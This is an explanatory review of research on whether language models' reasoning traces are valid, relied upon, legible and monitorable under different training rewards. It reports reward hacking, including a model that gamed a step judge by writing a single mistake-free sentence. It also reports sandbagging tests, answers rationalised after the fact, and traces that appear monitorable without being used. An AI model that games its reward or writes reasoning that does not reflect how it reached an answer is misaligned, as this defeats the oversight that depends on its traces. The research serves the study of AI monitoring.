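The program checks that the trace defines every symbol before using it, that each step uses exactly the quantities the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 fails the arithmetic test. Writing m = A + w in step 4 fails the second test, because it adds manatees (A) to ilea (w) when it should add salivary glands (Q) to ilea. Checking only the arithmetic would miss this error, because A and Q are both 21 and the step still gives the right number.

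These tests don't perfectly match ordinary mathematical validity. In this problem Q equals A by definition, so replacing one with the other is valid algebra, but the program rejects it. The program also doesn't check how a step combines its quantities, so a trace can pass even if it multiplies the wrong pairs.

### Right answers on longer problems

The models have 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a design similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Puduppully and colleagues trained them from scratch to imitate correct traces with no unnecessary steps, on problems that need at most 15 operations. They tested the models on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty. Accuracy was 100%, to the nearest tenth of a percent, at every problem length seen in training. On longer problems, accuracy fell and more of the right answers came with invalid traces.

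| Operations needed | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces that passed the surface checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 19 of 20 |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 200 of 256 |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 328 of 595 |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 384 of 750 |

A reader can do the surface checks, which cover form and arithmetic, without comparing the trace with the problem. None of the 750 invalid traces in the bottom row failed because of an arithmetic error. In 234 of them, the model used the wrong quantity but still got the right value. In another 119, a wrong value had no effect because the model later multiplied it by zero. For example, in one trace the model multiplied the number of organs in a cheetah by the number of cells in the wrong organ, but the cheetah had no organs, so the product was zero either way.

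Such luck is probably more common in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics, because small numbers often coincide and about 15% of the answers are zero. The strict test of dependencies also slightly inflates the count of invalid traces. But even if all 234 traces with the right value counted as valid, 22% of the right answers to the hardest problems would still have invalid traces.

The full check remained very informative on the hardest problems, where 94% of valid traces ended in a right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. Valid traces accompanied 68% of right answers and 6% of wrong ones, an evidence ratio of about 11. The ratio must be lower for a reader who can check only form and arithmetic, but its value is unknown because Puduppully and colleagues break down the failures only for right answers.

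These results come from one main training run. A second run scored only 47.3% on the hardest problems, but 68% of its right answers had valid traces, the same share as in the main run. Doubling the length of training raised that share only to 71%. None of the runs matched the original study, in which Ye and colleagues reported fully valid solutions to 76.8% of these problems. The main run here reached 39.7%. A better-trained model might well produce fewer invalid traces.

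### Borrowed and scrambled traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on bad traces followed by right answers. Some models learned from traces that belonged to other problems. For others, the researchers shuffled together the tokens (words and pieces of words) from the opening sentences of each trace. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
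|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Borrowed from other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models trained on borrowed or scrambled traces never wrote a valid trace. When asked about a shark's bones, the borrowed-trace model wrote three lines about canned peas and broth, then correctly answered 11. When asked about the animals in a "Newt Nook", it wrote almost the same three lines and correctly answered 7, so those lines can't have determined which answer it gave.

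The 82% is less surprising than it sounds because most of the familiar problems are short. The model solved nearly all of those that needed up to four operations but only 20% of those that needed 15. On longer problems it did little better than a model that always answers zero. The model with no trace did slightly better at every level, so the borrowed traces didn't help. A small model can evidently solve short problems without writing out its steps.

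With 30% of the sentences in its traces scrambled, the model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model with no trace. In one example, it wrote a garbled block and then used the values 13 and 22 in readable steps. Both values were correct for quantities the block should have defined, so the model apparently used text that no person could follow. The lack of valid traces is weaker evidence here, because one garbled block makes the whole trace fail even if the rest is correct.

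### Planning, imitation and reliance

Ye and colleagues drew a much more favourable conclusion from iGSM. Their models solved longer problems than any they had trained on, and almost always left out unnecessary quantities. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal states. Before a model wrote its first step, they could use the probes to predict with high accuracy which quantities the solution would need. They concluded that the models had learned to plan. Their accuracy figures counted only fully valid solutions, so we can't tell from them how often a right answer came with an invalid trace.

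Puduppully and colleagues object that the models may have learned to leave out unnecessary steps by imitation, because their training traces contained none. When they trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the standard model. They also noticed that every training question asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When they asked for a different quantity instead, 89% to 97% of the unnecessary quantities the model computed belonged to the original chain.

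They conclude that a short solution is not enough to show planning. That is fair, but the model usually chose the right quantities even for the changed question, a kind it had never seen in training. Among the 20-operation problems it answered correctly, only 3.7% of traces contained an unnecessary step, or 9.6% when the problems included more irrelevant facts. The objection also doesn't explain the probe results, although a probe can show only that information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

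Unlike those two studies, *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) measured reliance. It used even smaller models, which learned to evaluate expressions such as 2 × 9 − 19 by writing 18 − 19 and then the answer. After training, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number.

When the training examples had no errors, the model's answer followed the altered step. The model could have fitted those examples equally well by ignoring the step and calculating from the original expression. The researchers suggest that training favoured the simpler rule of using the written step, which takes one operation instead of two. They then corrupted some of the intermediate steps in the training data but left the final answers correct. Above a certain error rate, the models stopped relying on the written step and worked from the original expression.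 The model with borrowed traces may have learned to ignore them for the same reason, since those traces were no guide to the answer.

Puduppully and colleagues conclude only that right answers and valid traces don't always occur together in their experiments, and that mismatches are more common on problems harder than those in training. An invalid trace doesn't rule out useful internal reasoning. The researchers also warn against applying figures from such small models directly to the leading ones.

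### Questions about a text

Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-wrote the iGSM study, leads a group at Arizona State University that has done similar experiments on other tasks. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) uses questions about a text. A typical question gives a person's employment history and asks where else the person worked while at a certain university. The trace has two steps, naming the type of question and picking out the relevant facts. A program can therefore write a correct trace, or an incorrect one with the wrong type and the wrong facts, and attach either to the right answer.

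The results were mixed. On the employment questions, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on incorrect traces, 52.9% after correct ones and 60.3% after training on answers alone. On real search-engine queries, it scored 26.3% with correct traces, 20.3% with incorrect ones and only 3.4% with answers alone. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 82.0% on the employment questions with correct traces and 79.3% with incorrect ones, but it did best with no traces. These tasks show that a model can often learn to answer well without correct traces, though such traces did help on the search-engine queries.

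The group also tested legibility by asking 100 people to rate four kinds of trace, 25 per kind. Training on the long traces of DeepSeek's R1 gave most of the models their highest accuracy, but readers rated those traces only 3.3 out of 5 for helping them understand the answer. Readers gave the short traces written by the program 4.9, though training on them generally produced the lowest accuracy.

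Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, improved models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by training them on stronger models' reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers. They suggest this worked partly because many of the steps were valid, and partly because models learn more easily from text written by another model than from text written by people. The first explanation can't apply to traces about an entirely different problem.

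### Finding a way through a maze

Traces from other problems were much more useful in mazes. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. The traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing each square it considered and the estimated length of a path through it. A program can replay such a log and find the first illegal move.

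One model trained on 500,000 mazes with correct traces solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7% of those solutions had valid traces. As in iGSM, validity fell on harder problems. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, the share of right answers with valid traces dropped from 87.9% at familiar lengths to 51.8% at the greatest length tested.

A model trained on traces borrowed from other mazes solved 83.3%, slightly more than the model trained on correct traces, whereas a model trained without traces solved only 10.0%. On a second, more cave-like type of maze, the model with borrowed traces solved 89.1% and the model with correct traces 56.2%. *Position* (2025), a paper from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the traces may matter more than their meaning. Consistency can't be the whole explanation, because the borrowed traces in iGSM also followed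 a consistent pattern and did not help. Puduppully and colleagues point out that harder iGSM problems need longer chains of calculation, while the mazes vary in structure within a grid of fixed size.

The advantage also disappeared when Valmeekam and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text. Borrowed traces were worse than no traces on four of the five maze types. Correct traces were the best or nearly the best on four types, and on one of these they raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%.

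All the results so far come from models trained by imitation, but Valmeekam and colleagues also trained their small maze models further with GRPO. The model that had learned from correct traces on the first type of maze became more accurate, and its traces stayed valid. On the cave-like mazes, the corresponding model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its right answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

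This fall is surprising at first because the theorem on answer-only reward seems to predict a rise. Before GRPO, across all five types of maze, nearly all of the model's valid traces led to a right path, compared with about 10% of its invalid ones. The share of traces that were valid rose from 39.7% to 41.8%, then fell to 32.8%. By that point, about 53% of the invalid traces led to a right path. A highly successful shortcut would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not identify one.

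Rewarding the steps as well as the answer might prevent this. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used GRPO to train models of 100 million parameters on problems much like those in iGSM. They report that adding a process reward, which a program computed from the correct dependencies, reduced reward hacking and made the reasoning more accurate.

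## Experiments that reward only the final answer

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described alongside R1 in January 2025, came close to a pure test of what outcome reward does to reasoning. Developers usually train a model to imitate worked solutions before they start RL, but RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes R1-Zero as RL applied directly to a base model, which has learned only to continue text. DeepSeek rewarded the model for right answers and for following a format that put its reasoning between two markers, but not for what the reasoning contained.

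DeepSeek-R1-Zero became more accurate on competition mathematics and learned to write out its reasoning without any examples to copy, but its traces were hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first trained the model on some readable worked solutions and added a reward for the share of words in the target language. It reported that this reward slightly lowered performance. Perhaps mixing languages had helped the model a little, or any second reward makes the first harder to optimize.

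Wen and colleagues use their theorem on answer-only reward to explain R1-Zero's poor readability. They argue that the base model's flawed reasoning sometimes reached right answers, so it needed correcting with good examples before RL. That would explain invalid reasoning better than it explains mixed languages, since a proof half in Chinese and half in English can be valid. A simpler explanation for the mixed languages is that the reward didn't depend on language. Later experiments measured validity, reliance and monitorability separately, and the results vary a good deal.

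### Right answers with valid reasoning

The most favourable evidence comes from Wen and colleagues' own experiments, which grew out of a dispute about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem gives the right answer. Yue and others had reported in 2025 that RL-trained models do better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models catch up when K is large. They inferred that RL only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce.

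Wen and colleagues object that Pass@K counts lucky answers. In the AIME, an American mathematics contest, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. Wen and colleagues instead propose CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and valid reasoning. If a model makes G attempts and D of them meet both conditions, the estimate is 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K), where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from n. For example, if 5 of 10 attempts are right but only 2 of those have valid reasoning, Pass@3 is 92% and CoT-Pass@3 is 53%.

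The experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RL on mathematics problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the base model caught up on Pass@K as K grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every value of K up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 exam, which the base model can't have seen because the contest took place after its training data ended.

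One 2024 problem gives a good idea of what the stricter measure excludes. Each corner of a regular octagon is red or blue at random, and the question asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was red. Qwen2.5-32B counted the colourings that work:

| Blue corners | Model's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 |
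| 3 | 40 | 56 |
| 4 | 46 | 22 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

The model wrongly ruled out colourings in which blue corners are next to each other. Its count is 8 too low for two blue corners, 16 too low for three and 24 too high for four. These errors cancel, so its final probability, 115/256, is right. Because they cancel exactly, the model likely remembered the answer and wrote working to fit it, although the cancellation could be chance.

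#### How far to trust the grader

People can't check thousands of long solutions by hand, so Wen and colleagues used a model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the grader. It has a quarter as many parameters as the models it graded. It sometimes gave different verdicts on the same solution, so the researchers ran it three times on each one and reported results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times. The trained model scored well even when solutions had to pass all three times.

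They argue that repeating the check makes false passes rare, but three checks by the same model aren't independent, because a kind of mistake the model consistently fails to detect will pass all three.

The manual checks have a similar limitation. Wen and colleagues mainly checked hard problems where the base model had reached a right answer through flawed reasoning, and the solutions they print with the grader's comments all come from the base model. This is good evidence that the grader catches crude errors like the one about the octagon, but much weaker evidence that it catches any subtler errors that remain after RL, which matter just as much to the comparison.

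Grader errors could also have narrowed the gap. At K = 1,024, one false pass is enough to count a problem as solved, which helps a model that reaches many right answers by bad reasoning. The result on the 2025 paper is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The advantage didn't appear on every benchmark. On two easier ones, MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model needed only a few attempts to produce a valid solution, so RL could improve little. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers, the trained model did no better than the base model. It had been trained only on math problems with whole-number answers.

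#### What happened during training

Wen and colleagues repeated the training on about 17,000 problems to see when the improvement began. Their model was right on about 44% of single attempts, compared with more than 50% in the original project. The share of right answers that came with valid reasoning rose from the first few steps onward, as the theorem predicts. CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 AIME improved noticeably within 20 steps.

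However, answers improved faster than reasoning. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training problems right on nearly every attempt, but a substantial share of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. Accuracy on the harder problems also rose faster than the share of right answers with valid reasoning. Once nearly every answer to a problem is right, GRPO has almost no differences in reward to learn from, so any remaining flawed reasoning can persist.

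The share of right answers with valid reasoning is only the numerator of the evidence ratio. The denominator is the share of wrong answers with reasoning that looked sound, which Wen and colleagues didn't report. If that share rose by the same factor, a reader would learn no more from the trained model's reasoning than from the base model's.

### Tasks that a model can do without its trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found a much less encouraging pattern in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). They used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time, with 20,000 examples of each. The puzzles included ciphers, small Sudoku grids, rotating a table of numbers and finding the shortest path. The main model had 3 billion parameters and could already follow instructions, but had not been trained to reason before answering.

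They measured two things. The first, causal importance, is a form of reliance. The researchers cut a trace after each token in turn and make the model answer at once. They record the probability that it gives to the answer it reached with the full trace. If p_k is this probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after all T tokens, then

causal importance = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p_k, p_T) for k = 1 to T.

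JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are the same. A model that gives its answer a 95% probability before it has written anything, and throughout its reasoning, scores zero. A model that gives its answer a 5% probability until the last few steps, and 95% after them, gets a high score. A high score can be misleading if the model answers badly only because suddenly cutting off its reasoning disrupted its output.

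The second measure, sufficiency, tests what another model can get from the trace. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace and give the rest to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which must follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the original question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The researchers note that this test is lenient, because a trace can pass with some of its steps missing. The results hardly changed when they used GPT-4.1-mini instead.

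During training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer on those tasks was in effect fixed before it wrote the trace. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the other tasks.

These results show that rising accuracy is a poor guide to what is happening in the trace. Changes in accuracy were barely correlated with changes in causal importance (0.17, which could easily be chance) and moderately correlated with changes in sufficiency (0.57). The results don't show that outcome reward generally damages reasoning, since on more than half of the tasks neither causal importance nor sufficiency typically fell.

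Some of the final traces contain almost no reasoning. On the Sudoku grids, the 3-billion-parameter model restated the rules, wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers, and gave the answer. On a puzzle called Futoshiki, the whole trace from a Llama model of similar size was "reasoning process here", the placeholder that marked where its reasoning should go in the instructions.

#### Training the same model to answer directly

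Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need a trace for these tasks. To test this, they trained it again on the same puzzles with the same settings, but told it to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model with a trace was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the model without one. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the model with a trace was 18 points more accurate.

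The comparison explains why the traces decayed. When a model can find the answer without its trace, good and bad traces earn nearly the same reward, so the theorem on answer-only reward predicts almost no push towards valid reasoning. The trace can then shrink to an empty formula without lowering the model's reward. The model never wrote any useful steps, so the trace isn't hiding them, but a reader has nothing to check.

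The results also depended on model size. With 1.5 billion parameters, most tasks ended low on both measures. With 7 billion, sufficiency generally improved, but causal importance was still close to zero on some tasks. Both measures rose when the researchers first trained on worked examples or rewarded the measures directly.

#### A convincing triangle

The same training had a better effect on the hardest problems in the MATH collection of competition questions. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The 45-point gain in accuracy is below the 50-point threshold seen in the 40 puzzles, so that threshold evidently doesn't apply everywhere.

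Yu and colleagues print one of these problems to illustrate how much clearer the traces became. The problem is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. Before training, the trace stopped after describing the two inequalities. After training, the model went on to identify the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculated its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The answer is right, but the region is actually a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), whose area is also 4.5.

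This trace could score well on both causal importance and sufficiency. The first model may have used it to reach 4.5, and a second model could follow it to the same answer. Both measures can rise while the reasoning is still wrong, so Yu and colleagues' better results aren't evidence that the reasoning is valid, and their worse results don't contradict Wen and colleagues.

### An early rise in monitorability

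Other researchers had noticed that monitorability often improves in the first stage of RL even though nothing rewards it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested how general this is. The researchers trained two small models that could already write long traces, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had derived from R1. The rewards depended only on the answer and the format. They varied the training data, using mathematics, code, science, instruction-following or a mixture. Instruction-following tasks ask the model to obey explicit constraints on its response.

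Most of the tests plant a hint in a question, as Anthropic did in its tests of released models, and use Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the monitor that looks for the hint's influence. Sensitivity is the share of affected cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected cases that it doesn't flag. The score, called g-mean², is sensitivity times specificity. A monitor that flags 90% of the affected cases and doesn't flag 60% of the others scores 0.54. One that flags everything scores zero, because its specificity is zero, and one that flags each case with 50% probability scores 0.25 on average.

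The early gain is the best score in the first 300 training steps minus the starting score. The late gain is the further change between steps 300 and 800. Both are averages over the two models and several kinds of test question.

| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
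| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers calculated it. The best of several noisy scores tends to be higher than the starting score even if nothing has changed, and the late gain is then measured from that peak. Noise alone is unlikely to produce gains of 0.15 or more, but it could explain some of the apparent stall.

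Some losses also don't show up in the averages. When Qwen3-4B trained only on science, its score fell slightly on science questions. It fell much further on code and on a test of whether a monitor can tell that a model is deliberately underperforming.

Instruction-following data helped even when it came last. Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on everything else, then for 600 steps on instruction-following alone. Qwen3-4B reached a peak of 0.639, compared with 0.542 for the version trained without such data, and the smaller model reached 0.566, compared with 0.420. These models were trained for 1,200 steps rather than the 800 used for the others, so the extra training may explain some of the improvement. Training the smaller model on instruction-following alone also made it considerably worse at other tasks.

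Among models that hadn't trained on such data, those that followed instructions better were no more monitorable, and sometimes less so. Accuracy correlated positively with monitorability on some subjects and negatively on others.

#### Why the score might rise

As monitorability rose, the models' responses generally became less varied. Xiong and colleagues suggest that RL narrows a model to a few regular patterns of reasoning, which are easier for a monitor to read. They also looked at the models' attention and found that in more monitorable models, the answer drew less on the reasoning and more on the question, the opposite of what they had expected.

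This is a little worrying, because the hint is in the question. A model that goes through everything in the question will mention the hint, and the monitor will detect it, even if the trace had little to do with the answer. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability" for this reason. As a check, they changed the conclusion at the end of a trace to see whether the model's answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, this measure of reliance mostly rose and fell with g-mean². For the smaller model, the two agreed well on mathematics but not on some general questions, so its scores are harder to interpret.

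The difficulty of the training problems strongly affected the smaller model's score. The researchers sorted mathematics problems by how many of 16 attempts the model got right, then trained it for 400 steps on each group. Its average score was 0.39 after easy problems, 0.36 after a mixture and 0.21 after hard ones. They attribute the low score to the model rarely solving the hard problems, so that it received too few rewards to learn any consistent way of reasoning.

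When the researchers raised the limit on response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, accuracy improved slightly but the average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29. This may be because the important sentence is harder for a monitor to pick out in a long, repetitive trace.

### Illegible traces

If outcome reward gives models no incentive to write readable traces, the traces might eventually become unreadable. Julian H, RohanS and colleagues investigated this in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project for SPAR, a research mentoring programme. They did so because monitoring traces can be a mainstay of AI safety only if more capable models keep writing traces that people can monitor.

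The best-known evidence that traces do become unreadable is Arun Jose's comparison of 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Jose reported that R1, R1-Zero and Qwen's QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters in their reasoning, then wrote clear final answers. Anthropic's Claude models were easier to read. Illegibility tended to increase with question difficulty and, among models with similar training, with model size.

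Jose also tested whether the models used the illegible text. The test cut a trace off at a threshold of legibility and gave the model only the part before the cut. Accuracy fell by 53%. The loss of illegible text may not account for all of the drop, because the cut also removed any readable steps that came later and shortened the trace, and models usually do worse with less room to reason. Cutting readable traces at the same places would show how much of the drop came from lost length.

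The blogger nostalgebraist suspected that the R1 results had a more basic problem, because Jose had run R1 on an outside company's servers and that company may have set the model up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on a different company's servers, using the same 100 science questions, with three attempts at each and GPT-4o as the grader of legibility.

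| | Original company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly right answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the second company scored above 5 for illegibility, and nostalgebraist found none that was really illegible. Accuracy differed most on the questions where the original traces were least legible. On questions with an average illegibility of 7 or more, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new ones. A faulty installation of the model would explain both the gibberish and the wrong answers.

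Jose replied that this was "pretty convincing" and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. Jose also said that the grader had given bad scores to some traces that were readable but hard to follow. The results for QwQ may be less affected, though Jose wasn't confident of that. Jose still defended the claim that illegible reasoning can help a model, even if readable reasoning would have helped it more. That is possible, but the 53% figure can't establish it without a control for length.

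#### The case of o3

OpenAI's o3 is a stronger example. Its traces contain phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and nobody has attributed them to a faulty server. People disagree about whether outcome reward caused these phrases, and comments on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* set out the two main positions.

One commenter, who had worked on an analysis of o3's traces, holds that outcome reward by default produces a gradual change in vocabulary and meaning. On this view, a model that writes clear English has probably had some training on its traces. The commenter had also seen traces that o3 wrote after its capabilities training but before its safety training. Those traces already used familiar words in odd ways, but the endless repetition was much rarer. The repetition therefore seems to come mostly from the safety training, which did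 act on the trace directly.

Another commenter replies that o3 is the exception. Models from many other companies, including some that are more capable than o3 or have probably had more RL, write traces much closer to ordinary English, and even R1-Zero is easier to read. The commenter thinks a model that starts RL with readable habits may well keep them, and complains that the opposing view is hard to test if every readable trace can be attributed to undisclosed training.

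Companies rarely publish everything they reward, so neither o3's hard-to-read traces nor the readable traces of other released models can show how outcome reward affects legibility. R1-Zero is better evidence because DeepSeek described its rewards. It suggests that outcome reward can produce traces that are awkward to read and mix languages, but it gives no reason to expect gibberish.

Legibility is difficult to measure. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes trouble reproducing the OpenAI models' behaviour in open models, and limits to using a model to judge legibility. GPT-4o's impression of a text also doesn't establish whether a reader can use it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* came closer to testing this by having weaker models continue the reasoning of stronger ones.

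### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because they measure different properties. The Sudoku trace is easy to read, but the model didn't rely on it and nobody could get the answer from it. The octagon solution is also easy to read, but it is invalid. Only Wen and colleagues measured validity, so their result is the most relevant to whether a reader should believe an answer, though it also depends the most on a fallible grader.

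Much of the remaining difference depends on whether the model needs its trace. A 3-billion-parameter model can learn to rotate a small table of numbers without writing out steps, but a 32-billion-parameter model can't solve most AIME problems that way. When the answer depends on the written steps, rewarding the answer indirectly rewards the steps. This works only if the model solves the problem often enough to learn from it. Xiong and colleagues' hard problems presumably needed plenty of reasoning, yet training on them did least for monitorability because the model so rarely solved them. Training seems to work best on problems that the model can sometimes solve with written steps but can't solve without them.

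The starting model also matters. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, tasks that began with high causal importance or sufficiency tended to end with it, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.62 respectively. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a chess study, is better evidence of cause because the researchers varied the training before RL. They trained a model either to name the best move directly or to write out sequences of several moves, then applied RL. Both versions ended up playing about equally well, though the one trained on single moves was slightly better. But that version's reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose, while the version trained on sequences gave reasoning that matched its play.

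A developer who tracked only how well each version played would have picked the first. Rewarding good moves didn't fix that version's reasoning, presumably because the model had already learned to choose moves without reasoning.

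## Experiments that reward the approval of a judge

If rewarding good results doesn't fix bad reasoning, a developer can have a judge reward the reasoning itself. Doing so raises the evidence ratio if it improves the reasoning behind right answers, and lowers it if it makes the reasoning behind wrong answers more convincing. Most experiments measure only one of these effects, so estimates of the change in the ratio are often rough.

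### Grading steps and grading answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of reward. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways on school word problems, and raters then checked the steps behind 200 right answers from each version. The steps behind one right answer, to a problem about face masks, included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

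The best version had reasoning errors in 3.4% of its right answers, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier model. This is weaker evidence for step grading than it appears, because the judge used to train that version had learned only from final answers. A judge trained on people's step labels did about equally well.

| Training | How the model chose among 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with a reasoning error |
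|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Judge trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Judge trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then RL with a judge trained on answers | Same judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL with a judge trained on steps | Same judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

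In the top two rows, outcome and process feedback gave similar accuracy but very different reasoning. In the rows below, most of the improvement came from letting a judge choose among finished attempts. RL against the judge then changed the error rate by less than the raters' disagreement about what counted as an error.

A judge trained on whether answers were correct could also detect bad steps, because bad steps usually led to wrong answers. Its verdicts matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the judge than working out the answer. They warn that such a judge may not detect bad steps as well outside mathematics, because bad behaviour in other fields can help produce a highly rated result.

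One of their tests gives a rough estimate of the evidence ratio, with the judge as the reader. Each model declined to answer the 30% of problems on which the judge gave its solution the lowest scores. For the model that had imitated worked solutions, this reduced the share of given answers that were wrong from 14.1% to 2.7%. This means about 79% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones scored above the cut-off, a ratio of about 6. For the model trained by RL on final answers, the error rate fell only about threefold, which implies a ratio of about 3.4. Learning from good steps seems to have made the reasoning more informative as well as more accurate.

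Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for step labels, though in training judges, not the models that solve the problems. They trained judges on the same solutions with different labels, and the judges trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Part of the gap arose because checking the final answer also credits solutions that are right by luck. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the advantage of human step labels at about 8% and notes their high labour cost. A better judge raises the evidence ratio when it is used to select solutions, but these results don't show what happens when a model trains against it.

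A theoretical result also suggests that step labels are less necessary than they seem. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that the training data cover enough of the model's possible behaviour. However, the theorem is about learning to earn a high reward, which a model can do with invalid steps if the reward allows it.

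### Training against a step judge

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested step judges as the only source of reward. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME. One judge, from Skywork, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and its last estimate is the solution's score. The other, from Qwen, looks for the first mistake, and the solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step.

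With the Skywork judge, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen judge, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a judge that looks only for mistakes can't penalize it.

The Skywork scores had become almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If 4% of the answers were right and the average score was 0.8, the wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.79, because no score can exceed 1. The right answers could therefore have averaged at most about 1.26 times the score of the wrong ones.

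Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the Skywork gain came from wording by rephrasing the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning either, because so few answers to the training problems were right.

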